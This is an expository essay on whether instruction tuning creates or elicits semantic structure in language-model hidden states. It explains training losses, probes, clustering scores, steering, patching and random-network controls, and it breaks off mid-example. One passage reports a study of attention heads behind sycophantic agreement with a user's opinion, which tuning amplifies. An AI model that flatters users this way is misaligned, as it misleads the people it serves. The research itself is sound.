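# Is instruction tuning after next-token prediction enough to give language models semantic structure?

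## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers make the models behind chat assistants in at least two steps. They train a network on a very large body of ordinary text to predict what comes next, and then train it further on instructions paired with good answers. The network represents words and sentences as long lists of numbers, and the arrangement of those lists follows meaning to a surprising degree. The names of the months, for instance, lie roughly on a circle. The origin of this arrangement is disputed. The prediction step may produce it, or the instruction step may, or it may be little more than a record of which words occur together in text. Whether a model with such an arrangement understands anything is also disputed.

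The claim that instruction tuning after next-token prediction is enough to give a model semantic structure combines several of these questions. An experiment can answer one of them and leave the others open.

### From text to hidden states

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer of a Transformer, the standard design for language models, attention heads working in parallel bring information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The word "bank" starts with the same vector after "river" as after "savings", but the early layers produce different vectors for it in the two contexts.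 After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) uses fourteen mid-sized models, with hidden states of 2,304 to 5,120 numbers and stacks of 26 to 64 layers.

Geometry here means the distances, angles and directions among these vectors. Semantic structure is geometry that follows differences in meaning, such as category, time, place or truth. If the hidden states for animals are closer to one another than to those for tools, or if a flat boundary separates the hidden states for true statements from those for false ones, the model has semantic structure in that respect. Researchers measure it with methods ranging from plain distances to linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions fitted to the hidden states.

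The first, large-scale stage of training produces the base model. A base model may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions and answers, and often continues with preference training and reinforcement learning. In one common version, people rank several answers to the same prompt, developers train a second network, the reward model, on the rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

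### One loss, two sets of tokens

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a text of $n$ tokens, next-token prediction minimises

$$L_{\text{pre}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Each term is a penalty for surprise. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. For an instruction $q_1, \dots, q_k$ with the answer $a_1, \dots, a_m$, instruction tuning minimises

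$$L_{\text{tune}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(a_j \mid q_1, \dots, q_k, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, writes out both the pretraining loss and the tuning loss. They are the same formula with different weights. In pretraining every token has weight 1, while in tuning the answer tokens have weight 1 and the instruction tokens have weight 0. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes the tuning loss the same way. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) reports that the developers of Jais, an Arabic-centred model, also kept the pretraining objective for instruction tuning and masked the loss on the prompt.

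With a weight of 0, training doesn't score the model's predictions of the instruction, but the model still uses the instruction as input. The answer tokens attend to the instruction's hidden states, so training can change those hidden states too.

The weights of 0 for prompt tokens and 1 for response tokens can be changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for them, which is that scoring the prompt wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats them as one setting among many and raises the concern that ignoring the prompt leaves a model worse at handling unfamiliar ones. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) also included the instruction tokens in the loss. With Llama-2-7B and a tuning set of 2,996 examples, the average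 over 18 standard language tasks rose from 46.58 to 48.95. The gains varied considerably between tuning sets, and the method is not standard practice, but it shows that pretraining and instruction tuning differ little in form.

Instruction tuning usually keeps the next-token prediction objective and changes only the training data and which tokens count toward the loss. So the claim that prediction gives a model word statistics while instruction tuning gives it meaning cannot rest on a difference in objective. Reinforcement learning does change the objective, so a chat model trained with it is poor evidence about instruction tuning alone.

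### Creation, elicitation, sufficiency

On the creation reading of the claim, tuning makes semantic structure that the base model lacks. Finding that structure in the base model at similar strength, with the same inputs and measurement, would count against this reading. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports roughly this kind of evidence, but for attention heads that contribute to a model's agreeing with a user's stated opinion, rather than for geometry. In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the ten strongest heads in the early layers and nine of the ten strongest in the late layers were the same before and after tuning. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, so tuning seems to have amplified a mechanism that was already there.

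Elicitation is the rival reading. Here the base model has the structure, and tuning reorganises it or makes it usable. A structure that shows up clearly after tuning and not at all before would count against it, provided the measurement gave the base model a fair chance. (A base model has never seen the markers of a chat format, so a prompt full of them is not a fair chance.)

This reading resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. The hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a version of it the dominant perspective. Some of the figures from Shi and colleagues fit it fairly well, because tuning changed the model's behaviour far more than its measured competence. They tuned Llama-2-7B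 on 1,030 examples with the usual loss and tested it on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Its win rate rose from 0.01% to 33.06%, while its average on the 18 standard tasks fell slightly, from 49.32 to 48.79.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the idea into a quantity. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

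$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

If pretraining supplies a capability and post-training makes it accessible, the program needed to use that capability should be much shorter after post-training. The 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best accuracy with a randomly initialised network was 1.1%. The pretrained network reached 67.6%, but it needed a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to accuracy.

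This is good evidence for elicitation as a view about performance, with some qualifications. The lengths are only upper bounds, since nobody can compute the true minimum. The post-training data included training material for GSM8K. For a second model, SmolLM3, the best accuracy rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training did more than make an already attainable accuracy easier to reach. The results also don't measure geometry.

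Vergara-Browne and colleagues point to mathematical results that a Transformer's hidden states preserve all the information in its input. Some decoder, however complex, could therefore recover from a base model any property that the text itself determines. Saying "the information was already there" is then true but tells us almost nothing. So the dispute between creation and elicitation has to be about format, meaning whether the base model already arranges its hidden states by the property in a way that a simple measurement finds.

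Xu's experiment shows how the two readings can still be hard to tell apart. Xu took the average difference between hidden states for prompts that ask for an analogy and prompts that do not. Xu then added this difference to the model's hidden states, a method called steering, while the model answered a prompt that did not ask for one. Another language model graded the results from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and relevance. With steering, the base version of Qwen-2.5-14B scored 3.05 and the tuned version 3.14, while the base version of Gemma-2-9B scored 1.36 and the tuned version 3.90. Xu's explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data already contained instructions and answers, while Gemma's did not.

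Xu concludes that the direction exists in every base model and that exposure to instructions makes it usable. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because any two sets of prompts have an average difference. The similarity between the directions before and after tuning is better evidence. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, it is 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen pairs and 0.37 to 0.66 for the Gemma pairs. The Gemma figures are compatible with a good deal of reorganisation, and reorganising a direction thoroughly enough is hard to distinguish from creating a new one. Xu also concedes that a base model which does not follow instructions will score badly here whatever its hidden states contain. Llama-3.1-8B, which Xu lists as having had pure next-token pretraining like Gemma, scored 2.35 as a base model, so exposure to instructions may not be the whole explanation. In practice,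 a model labelled "base" may have seen instructions during training.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a cleaner way to distinguish the readings, at least for behaviour. Response tuning trains a base model on answers without the instructions. This cannot teach the model which answer goes with which instruction, so any ability it then has to match them must come from pretraining.

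The sufficiency reading is that the two stages together are enough, without any further ingredient such as perception or a different training objective. This could be true whether tuning creates the structure or elicits it. A single model that has a given structure after training only on text, and only in these two stages, would establish sufficiency for that structure. If the base model already has the structure, the two stages still suffice, but tuning did not contribute to its existence. Evidence against sufficiency would be a structure that stays missing from text-only models as they grow but appears once developers add images, or one that appears only after reinforcement learning.

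There are also arguments from principle. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) studies formal languages and a learner that can ask about assertions, which are roughly statements that two expressions have the same value. If each expression keeps the same value in every valid context, the learner can emulate the language after a finite number of queries. The paper also constructs languages in which values change with context and no finite number of queries is enough. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) traces a failure to next-token prediction itself rather than to the Transformer, and argues that good next-token predictors may still plan badly. Both results set limits on what training of this kind can fully achieve, but neither implies that a particular arrangement, of months or of true and false statements, cannot arise from text. The 2021 paper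 also makes no strong claim about natural language.

### Where surface statistics must stop

Surface statistics are properties of text that one can count without a model of what the text is about: how often a word occurs, how long it is, where it appears, and how often it appears within a fixed distance of another word. The sceptical view is that semantic structure reflects only these counts.

The list of surface statistics must be limited for the claim to be testable. If it included every regularity of text, it would include the probability of each token given all the tokens before it, and a perfect next-token predictor would by definition embody only surface statistics. The list would also include any fact about the world that leaves a trace in writing, such as which cities are in France. No geometry found in a text-trained model could then count against the sceptic.

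*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the Redescription Fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a system cannot have some capacity because its workings can also be described in humbler terms. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a set of hammers that strike strings. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) criticize linguists for a similar inference, from "trained on strings" to "can only represent strings". They reply that people learn language from sound but represent more than acoustic patterns. Their argument removes an objection to the idea that language models have abstract structure, but it doesn't show that any given model has it, which they say is an empirical question.

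A usable bound specifies the counts and the window before anyone looks at the hidden states. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same words and, within a five-word window, the same co-occurrences. They still differ in word order, so a test that also controls for position would add "the man was bitten by the dog", which reverses the order of the dog and the man in the first sentence but keeps its meaning. If the hidden states group the sentences by who bit whom, the specified counts for these sentences cannot explain the grouping. A bound that covers only word frequency is too tight, because exceeding it shows little.

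Geometry can follow meaning and also be predictable from co-occurrence counts, because the way people use words depends on what the words mean. A successful prediction from counts shows that the structure needs no richer source, but the structure may still be semantic.

### Having, using, understanding

A model has a structure if the geometry can be measured, and it uses that structure if its outputs depend on it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four conditions: an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the task, its format may be one that later processing can exploit, and the system may actually exploit it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The signals that leave the retina carry the identity of a viewed object, but in a format that needs much further processing. A rat in a maze could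 have a readable encoding of the walls' texture that has no effect on where it runs.

High accuracy from a linear probe therefore shows only that the information is present in a convenient format. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts a test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in which removing the information from the hidden states should reduce performance on the task that depends on it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so a model might represent a feature for translation but not for summary, which makes explanations less general. That is a fair objection to a definition of representation, but the restriction seems sensible as a rule for reporting experiments, since an intervention on one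 task is evidence about that task.

Saying that a model understands goes further than saying it has semantic structure, and how much further depends on the theory of understanding. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) counts embeddings and hidden states as statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, and reserves the term "representation" for states whose content plays a role in how the system works. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sets a lower standard. Its lowest grade, conceptual understanding, requires only that a model form directions linking the varied appearances of one thing or property. Higher grades require tracking facts about the world and finding a compact principle behind them. A good deal of semantic structure would therefore count as modest understanding by the second paper's standard but not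 by the first's, even when both are applied to the same hidden states. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, distinguish the question of what understanding is from the question of how one could tell that a model has it. Experiments on hidden states bear directly on the second question, but only after someone has answered the first.

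## Measuring semantic structure in hidden states

To measure a model's geometry, researchers must choose which words or texts to feed in, what prompt to put around them, and which layer and token to read the hidden states from. These choices can change the result a good deal, and papers differ in all of them.

### From texts to vectors

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, for example, Hollowell (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories for each pairing of 171 emotions with 100 topics, 205,200 in all. Every emotion was paired with the same topics, so a difference between two emotions can't simply reflect a difference in topic. Hollowell ran the stories through six versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 (three sizes, each as a base model and a tuned model). Each version received the stories as plain text with no chat markers,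 so the input was the same for all six. For each story, Hollowell averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onward, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Other studies use the hidden state of a single token. *Represented but misread* (2026), which looks for information about a text's authorship, uses the last token of the prompt because the model forms its answer there. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) also uses the last token, after a prompt about emotion. A prompt like that probably strengthens the signal, but the geometry then partly reflects the question, so the model may not arrange ordinary text in the same way.

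Most studies compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have cosines close to 1. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, compared texts about eight emotions in Llama and Gemma models. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, texts about the same emotion had an average cosine of 0.977, and texts about different emotions had 0.962. Anyone who saw only the second number would think grief and joy were nearly the same thing to the model. A common remedy is to subtract the average vector from every vector before comparing them.

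### Directions and probes

The simplest way to get a direction out of such vectors is to subtract one average from another. For texts $A$ that have some property and texts $B$ that lack it, the difference-in-means direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} h_i.$$

Hollowell's vector for an emotion is the average hidden state over the stories for that emotion minus the average over all stories. Hollowell then removes the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues vary most, since those probably reflect word frequency, length and formatting. As with Xu's direction for analogies, the existence of such a direction is not evidence unless it also sorts new texts correctly or the directions for many properties form a sensible pattern.

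Principal components are one way to look for such a pattern. For vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, the first component is the direction along which they spread out most,

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(u^\top (x_i - \bar{x})\right)^2,$$

and each later component does the same among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. The calculation uses no labels, so it can't invent a pattern to suit them, but it doesn't interpret the components either. Hollowell did that by correlating each emotion's position on the first component with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotion is, which were available for 45 of the 171. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six models, and the component accounted for 27% to 32% of the variance. So pleasantness is close to being the main way in which these emotion vectors differ. A property that moves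 the hidden states only slightly could be absent from the first few components and still matter to the model.

A linear probe does use labels. For a property with several classes it has the form

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where the softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities. Researchers leave the model as it is and fit only the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. For a quantity such as latitude they fit $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$ instead. Many papers report a probe's AUROC, which for two classes is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

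When hidden states have more dimensions than there are training examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit those examples perfectly, whatever the labels are. Keeman's test of whether a text is emotional used 192 texts, and the smallest hidden states in the study have 2,048 dimensions. Only the probe's score on examples it has not seen is therefore informative. Even a good score on unseen examples doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points to earlier work in which hidden states encoded properties that the model did not need for its task.

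### How tight are the clusters?

A probe needs only a boundary between groups. The silhouette score is stricter, because it asks whether members of a group are close to one another compared with everything else. For an item $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

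The score runs from −1 to 1, and papers report its average over all items. If a text about grief has an average distance of 0.80 from the other texts about grief and 0.837 from those about the nearest other emotion, its silhouette is 0.037/0.837, or 0.044. If the second distance is 0.88 instead, the silhouette is 0.08/0.88, or 0.091. The distances are made up, but 0.044 and 0.091 are the scores Keeman found for emotions in Llama-3-8B before and after tuning.

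Both scores are very low. In the worked example, the nearest wrong group is only about 5% further away than the right one in the first case, and 10% in the second. By the usual rule of thumb, a score above 0.25 indicates weak clustering, above 0.5 reasonable clustering and above 0.7 strong clustering, so both scores are below the threshold for weak clustering. In a plot of such data, the groups would overlap heavily.

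The rule of thumb is too strict for hidden states, though, because distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) simulated data with two real subgroups, and none of the raw datasets would have counted as clustered at the 0.5 threshold. Compressing the data to fewer dimensions raised the silhouette scores, so scores from compressed and uncompressed data aren't comparable.

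It is more useful to compare two ways of grouping the same vectors. Half of the texts Keeman compared use explicit emotion words, such as "devastated", and the other half are short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the silhouette was 0.044 when Keeman grouped the texts by emotion and 0.117 when he grouped them by kind of text. Grouping by kind of text gave the higher silhouette in four of the six models. Yet a probe on the base Llama model distinguished the eight emotions in the scenes with an AUROC of 0.988. These results are compatible because the silhouette is based on distance, which counts all 4,096 dimensions equally, while a probe can put its weight on the few that carry emotion. The evidence here is much better for the claim that the model separates emotions than for the claim that it is organised by emotion.

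Some studies use an algorithm to find the groups. For such groups, *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* reports the silhouette, how well the groups agree across random starting points, and how well they match the emotion labels. Groups can be tight and repeatable but unrelated to the labels. Hollowell sorted the 171 emotion vectors into ten families and found that seven or eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours were in its own family. Part of that overlap is guaranteed because the algorithm is designed to group neighbours together. Agreement between different starting points was 0.66 to 0.72, where 1 means identical families. Hollowell describes the families as soft but stable, which seems fair.

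### Comparing one geometry with another

Representational similarity analysis compares two spaces without matching up their dimensions. Researchers compute the similarity of every pair of items in each space and correlate the two lists:

$$r = \text{corr}\left(\{S^{\text{hid}}_{ij}\}_{i<j}, \{S^{\text{ref}}_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right).$$

The reference can be another model, a table of human judgements, or the model's own behaviour. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used behaviour to study how much of a model's geometry can be recovered from its answers alone. They tested eight tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns.

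In the forced-choice task, a model received a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Over 313 trials, each cue appeared once with every other noun. In the free-association task, a model produced five words associated with the cue, and repeated this 126 times for each cue. The two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials in total. Schiekiera and colleagues counted the responses to each cue, gave less weight to responses that were common for all cues, and used the cosine between two cues' weighted counts as their behavioural similarity.

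Forced choice correlated with the hidden states at 0.43 on average, and free association at 0.18. FastText, a set of word vectors learned from the contexts in which words occur, reached 0.20, and the average geometry of the other seven models reached 0.74. Schiekiera and colleagues report that forced choice recovers roughly 58% of the alignment that the other models provide, but this is a ratio of correlations, which somewhat overstates how well forced choice does. Squaring the correlations shows that forced choice explains about 18% of the variance and the other models about 55%, so forced choice explains about a third as much.

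They think the gap between the tasks arises because free association lets a model answer with any word, so two cues rarely share enough responses for a reliable comparison. This is plausible, and heavy compression of the free-association counts did improve the match. The tasks also differ because in forced choice the model is asked for the words "most similar or closely related" to the cue, which is nearly what the cosine measures. In free association, a model can reasonably answer "dog" with "leash", even though the two words are not close in meaning.

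Forced choice added a small amount of information specific to the model being tested, beyond what other models already predicted. Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression and tested how well it predicted hidden-state similarities for words left out of the fitting. It explained 56.9% of the variance with FastText, BERT (an older language model) and the other models' geometry as predictors. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%, and nearly all of the gain came from forced choice.

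The results also depend on how the vectors are extracted. Schiekiera and colleagues took each noun's vector from a question about its meaning, from each of the two task prompts, and from an average over 50 web sentences containing the word. The match to forced choice was best about 30% of the way through the layers with the three prompts, and about 72% of the way through with the averaged sentences. The mean correlation was 0.46 with either task prompt but 0.35 with the sentences, perhaps because averaging mixes a word's different senses and topics. So a claim that meaning resides in the middle or late layers is incomplete unless it states the extraction method. Comparing two models at one fixed layer could also make a shift in depth look like a loss of structure.

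Representational similarity analysis can show that two geometries agree overall, but not why they agree. The eight models probably learned from much the same text, which may be enough to explain the 0.74. Since all eight are tuned, the study also can't show which stage of training produced the geometry.

### Changing the hidden states

All of these methods only read the hidden states. Steering and activation patching change them while the model runs. Steering, as in Xu's experiment, adds a multiple of a direction,

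$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Patching overwrites the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ in one run with the state from another run:

$$h^{\text{target}}_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h^{\text{source}}_{\ell,t}.$$

If steering along the direction for joy makes a model write more cheerfully, the direction can influence the output, which geometry alone can't show. The model may still make little use of the direction without steering, since a large $\alpha$ pushes the hidden states outside their normal range. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found the emotion geometry in Gemma 2's largest base model and lists steering along the 171 vectors as future work.

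Patching uses states that the model actually produces. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that if overwriting a state changes the prediction, the model was using that state. Establishing what the patch carried across is harder. Keeman copied hidden states from texts with emotion words into runs on texts without them. When the two texts had different emotions, the patch succeeded in all 17 pairs. Keeman defines success as the answer shifting towards the source text's emotion, which would mean that the patch carried the identity of the emotion. But Keeman concludes that it carried only a general signal of emotional importance, and that the model then classified the target text correctly. This conclusion is inconsistent with the definition of success, so the result is weak support for either reading.

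A patch or deletion that changes nothing is also ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a toy network in which two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone has no effect, although the output depends entirely on the pair. Large networks have a lot of this kind of redundancy. Finding an effect is therefore stronger evidence that a model uses something than finding no effect is evidence that it doesn't.

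### Controls for the probe

A probe can learn its task without relying much on the structure it is supposed to detect. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced what is still the standard check. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict these random tags. They follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag.

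A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The second probe's 97.3% does not by itself show that the hidden states are neatly organised by part of speech, because that probe can learn an arbitrary labelling almost as well.

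For probes that predict a number, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values ten times and reports

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}},$$

which is 0 when the probe does no better on the real values than on shuffled ones.

A probe's control task has to allow the same shortcuts as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B,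 so position alone does not explain their performance.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reasonably questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. It tested a method that other checks had shown to be selective, and the method reached 74.48% on random tags. If the hidden states make each word easy to identify, they help with the random task too, so low selectivity partly reflects the hidden states. Low selectivity still means that the high score on the real task needs another explanation.

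### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control keeps the real labels but replaces the trained model with one that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper trained probes to separate positive from negative film reviews, using BERT and 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so averaging over a sentence roughly preserves which words it contains, and those words are often enough to tell a positive review from a negative one. The probes' success on the trained model therefore does not show that training organised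 the hidden states by sentiment.

This also happens outside sentiment tasks. *Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics* (Muthupari, Halder and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that random word vectors do as well as trained ones on some tests of who does what in a sentence. *PolyPythias* (2025) notes that an ordinary probe can map even random representations to the right labels, and it uses the untrained Pythia models (step 0) as a baseline.

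Newer methods, such as sparse autoencoders, have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model then describes each feature, and a score measures how well the description predicts which tokens activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found similar scores for trained and random Pythia models in many settings, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random vector. However, features in deeper layers of the trained models depended less on single tokens, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. A long list of features with sensible descriptions is therefore poor evidence of learned meaning,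 and features that activate on a range of different words are somewhat better evidence.

It also matters which weights are randomised. In an experiment on place names, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained token vectors of a small Pythia model and randomised only the layers above them. A probe for latitude and longitude explained about 45% of the variance from the token vectors alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the gap was clear by the final layer, but they improved only slightly on the token vectors, which already held most of the location information. The comparison isolates what the layers add, but it does not show that this information exists without training, because next-token prediction had trained the token vectors too.

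In a related check on emotions, Hollowell built vectors from the token embedding table alone. These correlated with pleasantness ratings at 0.48 to 0.51, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for vectors from the chosen layer. A good part of the structure is already in the token embeddings, and the layers strengthen it.

### Chance and confounds

With few items and many possible patterns, some pattern will usually turn up. A permutation test shuffles the labels many times and repeats the whole measurement each time. If $B$ shuffles give the values $T_1, \dots, T_B$, then

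$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the value for the real labels. The same formula works with random networks in place of shuffles. With 100 shuffles the smallest possible $p$ is 0.0099, which can be too coarse for a study that runs many tests. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 48 tests, for example, requires at least 959 shuffles. Hollowell used 5,000, and the correlations with pleasantness passed in all six models.

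Keeman's study shows why significance tests need correcting for the number of tests run. Keeman tested whether scenes about one emotion stay close together when their topics differ, so that grief over a death is near grief over a ruined career. For grief, the result was $p = 0.004$ in one model and $p = 0.006$ in another, and either would look significant on its own. But Keeman had run 48 such tests, for eight emotions in six models, and none was significant after correction. The design was also small, with a power of roughly 20% to 40%, so it would usually miss effects of the size observed. The question therefore remains open.

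A small $p$ indicates that the hidden states are related to the labels, but not whether the relation comes from the emotion or from particular words. If every text about grief contains the word "grief", shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the word and the emotion, so the test comes out significant either way. Separating the two requires texts in which the word and the emotion don't always occur together.

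Keeman tried to do that with scenes that contain no emotion words and show each emotion in three topics. A probe separated emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, but the emotional scenes were also more detailed, so it might have learned to detect vivid writing. To check, Keeman wrote 24 neutral texts that matched the emotional scenes in length, sentence structure and sensory detail. The probe classified all 24 as neutral, so vividness doesn't explain its accuracy. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. Wording did matter for telling one emotion from another, since the AUROC over the eight emotions was 1.1% to 6.6% lower without emotion words.

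Matching can cover only the confounds that someone has thought of, and one psychologist wrote all of Keeman's scenes without an independent panel to check them. Hollowell's stories have a similar weakness. A single language model wrote them, so the vectors could partly measure its habits in describing each emotion. *Represented but misread* complements matching by measuring how well classifiers do with the confounds alone. It trains classifiers on short sequences of characters and words, on 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and on the average of the input token vectors, and compares each with the probe on the hidden states. It also puts all texts from the same source in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe can't score well by recognising the source.

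## Predicting the geometry from word co-occurrence

Matched texts and shuffled labels each remove one suspected confound. Researchers can also count how often words occur near each other, calculate the geometry that these counts alone would produce, and compare it with a language model's geometry. The two are clearly similar for months, years, places and some taxonomies of nouns. An explanation based on these counts is the strongest alternative to the view that the models have learned something richer than word statistics.

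### From counts to vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted word pairs in English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 2.72 billion words of text. Two words form a pair if they are at most 16 words apart, and closer pairs get more weight. Let $P_{ij}$ be the weighted share of pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the overall share of word $i$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix is

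$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

If two words occur independently, $P_{ij}$ equals $P_i P_j$ and their entry is 0. Words that occur together three times as often as they would by chance have an entry of 1, and words that never occur together have an entry of −2, the lowest possible value. For moderate departures from chance, the entry is close to $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, an older measure called pointwise mutual information.

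The method word2vec, from 2013, gives each word a single vector. It adjusts the vectors so that words which often occur together point in similar directions and unrelated words don't. It has no layers and no way to respond to context. Earlier work, on which Karkada and colleagues build, showed that this training approximately solves

$$\min_W \; \| W W^\top - M^\star \|^2,$$

where row $i$ of $W$ is the vector for word $i$. The product $WW^\top$ contains the inner product of every pair of word vectors, so word2vec in effect looks for vectors whose inner products reproduce the co-occurrence matrix.

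The best solution has a known form. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ be the eigenvectors of $M^\star$, each with length 1, and order them from the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ downwards. With $d$ dimensions, the vector for word $i$ is

$$w_i = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\; \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i),\; \dots,\; \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\right),$$

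up to a rotation of the whole space. Anyone with the counts can therefore calculate the vectors without training anything. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the co-occurrence that pattern accounts for. With fewer dimensions than words, the vectors keep only the strongest patterns.

### Four seasons on a circle

A made-up example with four words shows how a circle can come out of a table of counts. Suppose the entry for a season with itself is 1, the entry for neighbouring seasons is 0.5, and the entry for opposite seasons is 0.2. Neighbours then occur together about 1.7 times as often as chance, and opposites about 1.2 times. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

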